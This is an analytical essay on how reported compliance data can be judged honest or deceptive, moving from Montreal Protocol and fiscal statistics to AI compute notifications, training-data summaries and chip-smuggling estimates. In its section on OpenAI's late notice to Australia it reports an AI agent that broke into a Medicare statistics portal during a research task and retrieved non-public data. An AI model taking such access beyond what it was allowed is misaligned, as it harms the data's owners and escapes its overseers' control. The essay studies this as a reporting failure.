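Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that compliance rates look good because most treaties require little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence of how they would behave under a demanding one. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they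 would have acted without it.

They illustrate the argument with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other ends the agreement for n years. Next year's losses count 95 per cent as much as this year's, so cheating doesn't pay if:

Gain from cheating once ≤ yearly benefit of the treaty × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a two-year punishment and 19 for a permanent one. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than they raise the treaty's benefit. In the model, two years of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even a permanent punishment can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

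Downs and colleagues consider the original Montreal Protocol shallow, citing economists who found that its cuts were mostly ones polluters were already prepared to make. The Protocol became much deeper in 1990, when members replaced a 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. Large-scale smuggling and illegal production of CFC-11 came later, as one would expect under the enforcement account. However, most governments seem to have carried out the phase-out, many with help from the treaty's aid fund, and this favours the managerial account.

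Neither article is mainly about data, but each implies a pattern of errors in reports:

| | If the cause is weak capacity | If the cause is deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Both ways, or one way for reasons unrelated to the limit | Towards the reporter's advantage |
| Countries affected | Mostly poor, small or new to reporting | Any country that finds the limit costly |
| Figures affected | Whatever is hard to count | Those that affect a limit, a payment or a reputation |
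| When limits tighten | Little change | More errors |
| What reduces errors | Training, clearer forms and time | Outside checks and penalties |

Weak capacity and deliberate deception overlap in practice, because false data are also easy to hide in a weak office. Missing reports make either problem harder to detect. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/6* records that in 1993 members noted "with satisfaction" that all the parties "that reported data" had met their obligations. That finding did not cover governments that had sent no data.

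### Signs of deceit and their innocent explanations

Errors that all favour the reporter are suspicious. A naval treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that several countries built ships heavier than they announced. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each about 20 per cent over. But when two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, American officials defended the difference by citing a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. Ships also tend to gain weight during construction, so an honest estimate made at the design stage will usually be too low.

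Figures may bunch just under a limit because someone adjusted them to fit, or because an office issued import licences until it reached the limit and then stopped. Chayes and Chayes quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that a legal line allows people to come as close to it as they can. An independent measurement can distinguish the two explanations. In Gujarat, auditors' readings clustered just below the pollution limit but engineers' repeat readings did not, so the clustering could not be explained by plants keeping their pollution just within the limit.

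Tests based on Benford's law are used to look for the unusual digits that invented figures can have, but honest estimates can have them too. An ozone officer who has no invoices and asks a dealer how much gas he sold last year will probably get a round number such as "about 500 kilos", and a column of such answers will contain far too many zeros and fives.

A government that refuses access may be hiding a violation, or it may be protecting trade or military secrets. In the 1970s, the United States put shelters over missile silos while crews worked on them, although it had promised not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct Soviet satellites. The shelters kept out the weather but also blocked the satellites' view, and the next arms agreement banned shelters that had this effect. Refusal is more worrying if the government also rejects every other way of showing that it is complying.

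Finally, a false account may change when someone challenges it. The Soviet Union said for years that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, was for tracking objects in space, but it eventually admitted that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Honest accounts also change, because officials find lost files or notice a misplaced decimal point. The new information in a revised account can help distinguish the two. An honest office will sometimes volunteer facts that its critics didn't know, whereas a dishonest one tends to admit only what its critics can already prove, as Syria did in many of its amendments.

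None of these signs proves much alone. Suppose that one wrong report in ten is a lie, and that a certain sign appears in 60 per cent of lies and 20 per cent of honest mistakes. Finding the sign raises the chance that a wrong report is a lie from 10 to 25 per cent. A second sign of the same strength raises it to 50 per cent, but only if the two signs are independent, which they often aren't. For example, a government that lowers its figure to just under the limit produces both a favourable error and bunching with a single change.

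### Five corrected figures

The Ozone Secretariat's list of eight cases still unsettled after the members' 2025 review includes the four countries that lowered their 2024 HFC figures to within their limits. A fifth, Sri Lanka, corrected its methyl bromide figure. The table shows how far each HFC figure was from the limit.

| | First figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 0.01% over the limit | 0.002% under |
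| Mozambique | 81% over | 0.5% under |
| Namibia | 18% over | 23% under |
| Uganda | 139% over | 9% under |
| Sri Lanka | 34 weighted tonnes, with a limit of zero | Zero |

All five corrections favour the country that made them. Eritrea's first figure was only 17 tonnes of CO2e over the limit, so any small downward correction would have ended close to it. This may explain why its corrected figure, which looks the most contrived, is the closest to the limit. Eritrea was also new to this work, and the Ozone Secretariat recorded that it sent its HFC figures for the baseline years only in 2024.

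Mozambique's correction is harder to dismiss. If a corrected figure were equally likely to fall anywhere between half the limit and the limit, it would come within half a per cent of the limit one time in 100. With three large HFC corrections in the table, the chance of at least one falling that close would be about 3 per cent. However, this calculation assumes that nobody was steering imports towards the limit. Mozambique adopted a decree in 2024 to control HFC imports, and if the government licensed imports up to the limit, an accurate figure would fall just below it. The first figure could then have been a mistake by inexperienced staff, as an official quoted by allAfrica stressed the need to train people in the field.

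Sri Lanka did not dispute how much methyl bromide it had imported, but said all of it was for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which is exempt. Its baseline for other uses was only 4.1 weighted tonnes. A sudden rise to 34 tonnes for banned uses would be surprising, so the explanation is plausible. Fumigators' records could confirm it.

The main reason not to infer a motive from these cases is that they were selected because the reported figures exceeded a limit. Suppose 100 countries each consume 90 per cent of their limit, and ten make honest reporting mistakes. Five report double the true amount and five report half. The Secretariat questions the five that reported 180 per cent, and they check their files and correct the figure to 90. Nobody questions the five that reported 45 per cent, because they appear to comply. An observer would see five corrections, all downward and all ending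 in compliance, although the original errors went equally in both directions. The same procedure would miss a government that exceeded its limit but falsely reported 95 per cent.

The other three cases on the list were still open in August 2026. Cabo Verde had reported nearly three times its limit and had not explained why. Saint Lucia's case was on hold. The Implementation Committee had approved a change to Guinea's baseline figures in 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, but Guinea was still 2 per cent over its limit. If governments could easily produce whatever figure they needed, these cases would probably not have lasted so long. Members also took non-compliance decisions on five other countries in 2025, including North Korea and Mali. Both had themselves reported the figures that showed their non-compliance, though Mali has since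 asked to revise its baseline.

A fairer test would choose countries at random, regardless of what they had reported, and check their figures against exporters' records and importers' invoices. Deceptive countries would understate their figures more often than they overstated them, especially if they were near their limits, whereas poor record-keeping would cause errors in both directions, including in countries well below their limits.

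### Tests on economic statistics

Economists have larger samples, because nearly every government publishes figures on its budget and economic growth. EU governments have a reason to understate their deficits, which EU rules limit to 3 per cent of national income. In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), Bernhard Rauch and colleagues tested whether the first digits of the deficit-related figures that member states reported for 1999 to 2009 followed Benford's law. Among euro countries, Greece's figures departed furthest from it.

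In October 2009 a new Greek government raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent of national income. A European Commission report published in January 2010 found both weak statistical methods and political interference, including deliberate misreporting.

The digit test therefore identified a real offender, but only after the misreporting was widely known. Belgium's figures also fitted poorly, but no comparable scandal followed there. Spain's fitted well, although the EU later fined Spain for misreporting its deficit. Omitting an item from the accounts may barely change the digit pattern in the remaining figures. Auditors can use the test to decide where to look first, but it can't distinguish deliberate misreporting from an unusual accounting method.

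In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with changes in night-time brightness in satellite images for more than 180 countries from 1992 to 2013. Places usually get brighter at night as they get richer. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstated yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, so that a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

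Weak statistical offices could not easily produce this result, because their errors should not consistently favor the government. Martínez also found that the gap varied with incentives. It was wider when growth was poor, and it appeared after countries had become too rich for certain kinds of foreign aid and so no longer gained by looking poor. A statistical office is unlikely to become less competent just as its country crosses an aid threshold.

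The method has weaknesses. Growth in farming or services may add little light, and the satellites of that period could not detect further brightening in the centres of large cities. Martínez adjusted for many differences between autocracies and democracies, but others could remain. An average for all autocracies also doesn't show that any particular one lied.

*Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?* (2021), by Noam Angrist, Pinelopi Goldberg and Dean Jolliffe, compared several sources of data and found no sign that developing countries manipulated growth figures more, on average, than rich ones did. But estimates for developing countries were more scattered, as one would expect where budgets are small and surveys are old. The two studies are compatible because one groups countries by political system and the other by income. Together they suggest that poverty makes figures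 less precise and that a lack of political accountability makes them more flattering.

### Governments misled from below

A national figure can be false even if the ministry that sent it was honest. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2015), by Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman, compared African governments' statistics with household surveys. From 2000, the vaccine alliance Gavi paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as fully vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Reported coverage for this vaccine rose faster than the surveys showed. This did not happen with the measles vaccine, which the same health services gave but which earned no payment. Poor record-keeping should have affected both vaccines, so the payment is more likely to be the cause.

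In the other pattern, the governments were probably the victims. When Kenya and other countries abolished school fees and began to pay schools for each pupil, official enrolment rose much faster than enrolment in household surveys. The ministry was paying schools for pupils who did not exist.

China's growth figures show how hard it can be for a national government to correct such errors. Provincial officials have long had career incentives to report high output, and the national statistics bureau marks their figures down. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Wei Chen and colleagues checked this adjustment against tax records. They concluded that it was about right until 2008 but too small afterwards, which made official growth nearly 2 percentage points a year too high. Other economists dispute this, and one estimate based on satellite data on night-time lights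 put China's growth above the official rate.

An auditor can find out who introduced an error by comparing the figures at each step. If local returns are already too high and the ministry has added them up correctly, the error started with firms, schools or provinces. Local officials may still have exaggerated because they knew the ministry wanted high figures. If the local returns are right and the national total is wrong, the ministry is responsible.

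### Governments that choose not to look

Some governments avoid learning facts they would have to report. American law calls this wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in 2011 as believing that a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A ministry would meet this definition if it cancelled a survey because it expected bad news, but not if it was careless and never thought to check.

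*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, shows that people who would not knowingly harm others may still avoid learning that they do. Students chose between an even split of $5 each and a split that gave them $6 and a stranger $1. When they could see both amounts, 74 per cent chose the even split. In another version, students had to click a button to see what the stranger would get. The click was free, but 44 per cent did not click. In the games where taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, only 38 per cent chose the even split. The experiment involved students and small sums, so officials in a ministry may behave differently.

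Some governments may have chosen not to monitor fish catches, rather than being unable to. Monitoring is expensive, but Downs and colleagues report that the rich countries responsible for many of the violations could have afforded to do so if they had thought it in their interest. They had little reason to count their own fleets' excess catch while other fleets were also breaking the rules.

A government may have an innocent reason for not obtaining information, even when it is free. The Ozone Secretariat offered exporting countries its data on 2024 imports, but most of them did not ask for it. Some may have preferred not to know where their gas had gone, but others probably had no staff with time to read the data. A government that keeps declining after someone has offered to do the work for it is harder to excuse.

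### Matching the remedy to the cause

Governments have become better at filling in the Montreal Protocol's forms with help from its aid fund, which pays for ozone units in developing countries, and from UN staff, who train them. Refindustry's *Asia-Pacific Countries Address HFC Data Challenges Together* (2020) describes an online meeting for 72 officials, held because international customs codes did not yet distinguish between most HFCs. Malaysia explained the national codes it had devised, and several neighbours already had their own. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the number of parties that reported by letter, email or other improvised means fell from 41 for 2020 to eight for 2024.

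However, fewer parties reported on time. For 2017, 190 parties met the September deadline, compared with 170 for 2024. The number dropped with the 2018 reports, before any country had to report HFCs, so the extra work of reporting them can't be the whole reason. Neither trend shows whether the figures became more accurate.

Clinics in South Africa provide a more direct test, because researchers could compare the clinics' reports with their registers. *Improving Public Health Information* (2012), by Wendy Mphatswe and colleagues, describes a programme in KwaZulu-Natal that trained staff, reviewed data monthly and audited clinics. The share of accurate figures rose from 37 to 65 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and the audits may have mattered as much as the training, but the clinics had no obvious reason to lie and their reporting improved with help.

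Technical help works less well if it addresses only one of several weaknesses. In 2017 the OPCW asked governments whether they lacked a law on collecting chemical trade data or an office to collect it. New customs codes can't fix either problem, which may be one reason the rate of transfer discrepancies hardly changed after the codes were introduced.

The Montreal Protocol's members combined help with a deadline. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, a country without complete data could hold developing-country status for only two years. That status brings later phase-out dates and access to aid. Members also encouraged such countries to seek help in establishing accurate data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/17* records that Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had reported by 2003 and no longer had temporary status, though others still had not reported. The threat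 of losing the status may have helped, but three of the five countries had also recently emerged from civil wars.

Regulating something easier to see can help against deliberate violations. From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers could legally discharge only small amounts of oil at sea, but actual discharges were 3 to 30 times the limit. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has these tanks, and being detained for lacking them cost a ship's owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit both the visibility and the penalty, and owners probably would not have paid for the tanks without both.

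Penalties for negligence are better suited to governments that don't check their figures, because nobody has to prove what an official knew. Since 2011 the EU has been able to fine a euro country that misreports its deficit or debt "intentionally or by serious negligence". It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the regional government of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over Salzburg's hidden debts. In both cases the national government paid the fine for a region's false figures, which gives ministries a reason to check what they receive, though two fines are too few to show whether they do.

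Statisticians who correct a false figure may also need protection from their own government. Andreas Georgiou took over Greece's statistical office in 2010 and put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 per cent of national income. The EU's statisticians accepted the figure, but Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating it. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty because he had not asked his board to vote on the number.

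## What AI developers and states report about compute and training data

No treaty yet requires governments to report how much computing power, or what data, their companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Reports under such a treaty would probably start from what developers and data-centre operators already report under national and regional laws, just as Montreal Protocol reports start from what chemical plants report. Nearly all of these laws took effect in mid-2025 or later, so there has been little time to test the reports made under them.

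### How to calculate training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a rough guide to a model's abilities because developers can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

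The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to make the estimate. The first uses the model's design:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), which matches the figure Meta published.

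The second method uses the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer runs 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, for 75 days. The total is just over the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, but only 9.0 × 10²⁴ at 35 per cent. The developer can look up the utilisation in its logs, while an outsider has to guess.

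The first formula also works only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The correct estimate counts only the parameters in use and comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. An official who knew only the model's total size could easily count all 671 billion and get 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

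### What counts towards the threshold

Under the Commission's general rule, developers count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but the guidelines list several exceptions. The table shows how these exceptions apply to an invented model.

| Activity | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Yes |
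| Generating private synthetic data that the developer used | 0.2 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data that it threw away | 1.8 | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score the main model's answers | 0.3 | No |
| Failed experiments that taught the staff something | 3.0 | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learned from | 20.0 | No |
| **Total that counts** | **10.5** | |

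Fine-tuning is further training of a model for particular uses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. Synthetic data is training material generated by an AI model.

This developer is just over the threshold of 10 and has to notify the Commission. If it forgot to count the synthetic data it discarded, its total would be 8.7. If it made all the synthetic data public, the total would fall to 8.5, because compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count. The largest exception is for compute used to train a larger model that then helps train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A developer can therefore keep a capable model below the threshold by spending most of the compute on the larger model first, though it may have to notify the Commission of the larger model too if it sells access to that model in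 the EU.

Developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer could honestly estimate 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that really took 1.25 × 10²⁵, and so would not notify anyone. This tolerance matters only near the threshold. Llama 3.1 already took almost four times the threshold in 2024, and no reasonable method would have put it under.

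According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Often the firm can't find out the original figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the limit is then a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the actual figure would be ten times higher, so the firm could take on duties only because the original developer didn't disclose its compute.

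California's law counts compute differently, mentioning the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the generation of synthetic data. Two governments comparing totals for the same model could therefore find a gap even if the developer followed both sets of rules exactly, much as exporters' and importers' figures for chemicals differ when they count mixtures differently.

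### Who reports what, and to whom

| Duty | What the report contains | Recipient | Who can check it | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification (since August 2025) | Estimated training compute and how the developer calculated it | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU training-data summary (since August 2025) | Types and sources of training data | The public | The AI Office | The same |
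| California's training-data law (since January 2026) | Summary of the datasets used | The public | No assigned body | None in the law itself |
| California's frontier-developer law (since January 2026) | Safety plans, reports on new models, serious incidents | The public and the state's emergency office | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety plans and incidents | The public and a new state office | That office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
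| EU data-centre reporting (since 2024) | Energy, water, waste heat, renewable power | An EU database | National authorities | Set by each country |

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

The EU notification is the only duty in the table that requires a compute figure. Developers must send the notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, which can be before training starts. They give the figure to two significant digits, and the Commission keeps confidential business information secret. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines, but its capacity is limited. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, which includes much more than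 checking compute.

In California, each developer decides whether it has passed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and it doesn't have to show the state its calculation. As with states that file no chemical declaration, an outsider can't tell whether a developer without a published safety plan is below the threshold or has ignored the law. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the developer's own safety plan, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

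In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Published summaries of training data

For the EU summary, developers fill in a template with three parts: general information, data sources and data processing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the detail required varies by source, to protect trade secrets, and that developers give the size of their data only in broad ranges. A large developer must name the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it copied from, ranked by amount of content, but can leave out the rest. The Act's preamble says that the AI Office should monitor whether developers fulfil this duty without checking the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

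Most leading developers at first published no summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The search found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The paper scores all five on up to 242 points of detail. The best was from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. It answered a question about whether the model was trained on public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

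The number of summaries grew quickly once the AI Office could impose fines. Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued the count. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the figures for August 2026. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The missing share was about a third both times because developers kept releasing new models. The lab's judgements about which models need a summary are preliminary, and it may have overlooked some summaries because developers publish them in many different places.

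By December the lab had graded 64 of the summaries. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. All six summaries with an A or A+ for transparency came from smaller European developers. Small teams can evidently fill in the form well, so lack of staff is a poor excuse for large companies. However, they probably have more trade secrets to protect and more lawsuits to fear.

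The grades measure how clear and complete a summary looks. "Correctness" is one of the headings, but the researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not test whether a developer had left out a source. A developer that falsely claimed to use only licensed data might score well, because the template requires little detail about such data. Bria AI, an image-model company, got high marks for a short summary saying it used only licensed data. There is no suggestion that this claim is false, but the grade is not evidence for it.

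The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the office. Companies risk fines if their replies are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation. The requests show that the office has identified companies that failed to disclose information, but they do not yet show that it has checked any company's answers.

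### Compute figures that developers no longer publish

In 2020, OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's training compute, size and training data, citing competition and safety. Other developers of closed models, whose parameters outsiders can't download, have mostly done the same. The figures outsiders quote for these models are generally estimates.

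*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index scores companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the test, because researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The low score for compute is therefore more informative than the drop in the average. The index predates most of the EU summaries, so disclosure about data has probably improved since, but those summaries contain no compute figures.

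A developer that withholds its compute figure from the public may still have obeyed the law and given the Commission an accurate figure. But researchers can't compare a confidential notification with other evidence, so they can't find errors in it.

### Gaps in the data-centre database

Since 2024, EU law has required operators of data centres with a capacity of at least 500 kilowatts to report annually on their energy and water use, among other things. The Green Web Foundation, which studies the environmental impact of the internet, puts participation in the first round at around 36 per cent. Nobody can calculate an exact response rate because, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, no country could supply full information on how many data centres it had. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports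 that some governments submitted nothing and that many of the figures submitted were incomplete or of poor quality.

Much of this looks like weak administration. Operators needed an identification number from their government to use the database. *EED reporting limps out of the gate* (Dietrich, 2024) reported that in September 2024 governments had not yet set up a process for issuing these numbers. Apart from Germany and the Netherlands, which had their own laws, countries were not enforcing the first deadlines. Some operators also lack the data. Many rent space to customers who own the computers, and a board member of EUDCA, the operators' trade association, asked whether an operator would be liable if its customers did not pass on their figures.

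The database would be of limited use for an AI treaty even with better response rates, because it doesn't record which models a data centre has trained and the public sees only combined figures. It mainly shows that a legal duty to report can fail if the authorities don't know who should be reporting, even when nobody has a reason to lie.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

Developers also report incidents in which their models cause harm. One such report, from 2026, has an unusually detailed timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

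| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email |
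| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |

The notice came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. The first part of the delay may reflect weak monitoring, since OpenAI found the incident only in a search through billions of runs. OpenAI then chose to wait before giving notice. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised and said it was better to inform people even with partial information.

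Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australia thus depended on a self-report that no Australian law on AI incidents required. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. Eight days later, government staff were still checking their own logs against the email, and the documents describe no false statement in it. The problem was delay, so a government that punished only false reports would have had no remedy.

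California's frontier-developer law gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It probably would not have applied to a statistics portal, because its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. If it had applied, notice would have been due by 27 August. New York's limit will be 72 hours. A deadline that starts when a company identifies an incident does not limit how long identification takes, and it could even discourage the company from looking for incidents.

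### What copyright cases revealed

Lawsuits have been the best test of what developers say about their training data. In a US civil case, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, so writers who sued AI companies could see records that the public could not.

Meta said in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on publicly available data. Documents from a lawsuit by the writer Richard Kadrey and others later showed that staff had downloaded books from LibGen, a large online library of pirated works, and used them in training. One internal memo proposed not disclosing this. Anthropic described Claude 3's training data as a mix of public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties and data it had generated itself. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books for its internal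 library. Not all of them went into training, and the ruling doesn't list the training sources for each released model. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the claim.

OpenAI listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 without saying what was in them. Court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that it had deleted both. An inspector who arrives a few years after a model's release might likewise find that the training data no longer exists.

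None of these public descriptions was clearly false. Anyone could download LibGen, so it was literally "publicly available", but few readers would have guessed that the phrase included pirated books. Vague wording protected the companies better than a specific false claim, which could have been disproved in court. These cases involve only companies that copyright owners chose to sue, and mostly concern books, so they can't show how often descriptions of other training data are misleading.

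The descriptions also predate the EU and California laws. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court is publicly known to have found a false compute notification or a false training-data summary under any of these laws. The absence of such findings is weak evidence that the reports are accurate, because outsiders have had few ways to check them.

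## Outside checks on reported AI compute and training data

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company or country has, even though they can't read a developer's confidential compute notification. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of firms design nearly all of them. The chips also need electricity, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment they require, whereas training data leaves far less evidence.

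### Chip sales and customs records

An estimate of AI compute usually starts with the chip makers' accounts. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the industry, takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, estimates how much came from each chip model, and divides by estimated prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data compares the resulting chip counts with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. Nvidia supplied both the revenue and the shipment figures, so the comparison tests Epoch's assumptions more than Nvidia's honesty. However, Nvidia prepares its accounts for investors and has no obvious reason to understate its sales to them.

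Sales figures don't reliably show where AI chips end up, because buyers can re-export them. For this reason, the United States has asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it receives, according to Fortune (2025). Customs records track the goods themselves, but their codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas.

Chips also cross borders inside other products. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import, net of exports, about 15 per cent of the world's chip production to account for what it uses. Yet the country records only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3 per cent of the world total. The rest presumably arrives inside servers, phones and cars.

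Mirror statistics have nevertheless shown a large gap. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Refrigerant smuggling tends to leave recorded exports higher than recorded imports, because the importer hides the goods. Smuggling AI chips breaches American export controls, but selling them inside China is legal, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide them.

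The gap could also have an innocent cause. China records imports by country of origin, so if a dealer in Singapore sold a Malaysian-made server to China, Malaysia might record an export to Singapore while China recorded an import from Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth a total of $13.4 million, or less than half of one per cent of the Malaysian gap. But it could count only chips named in the documents, and it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

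### Estimates of smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to the end of 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for the same period, 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's AI compute.

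Epoch combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

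The first estimate depends most on the detection rate. If the known cases delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents and investigators detect 25 per cent of smuggling, the true total is 600,000. At 80 per cent it is about 190,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI used roughly this range of rates, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

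The three groups' similar estimates of smuggling provide less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

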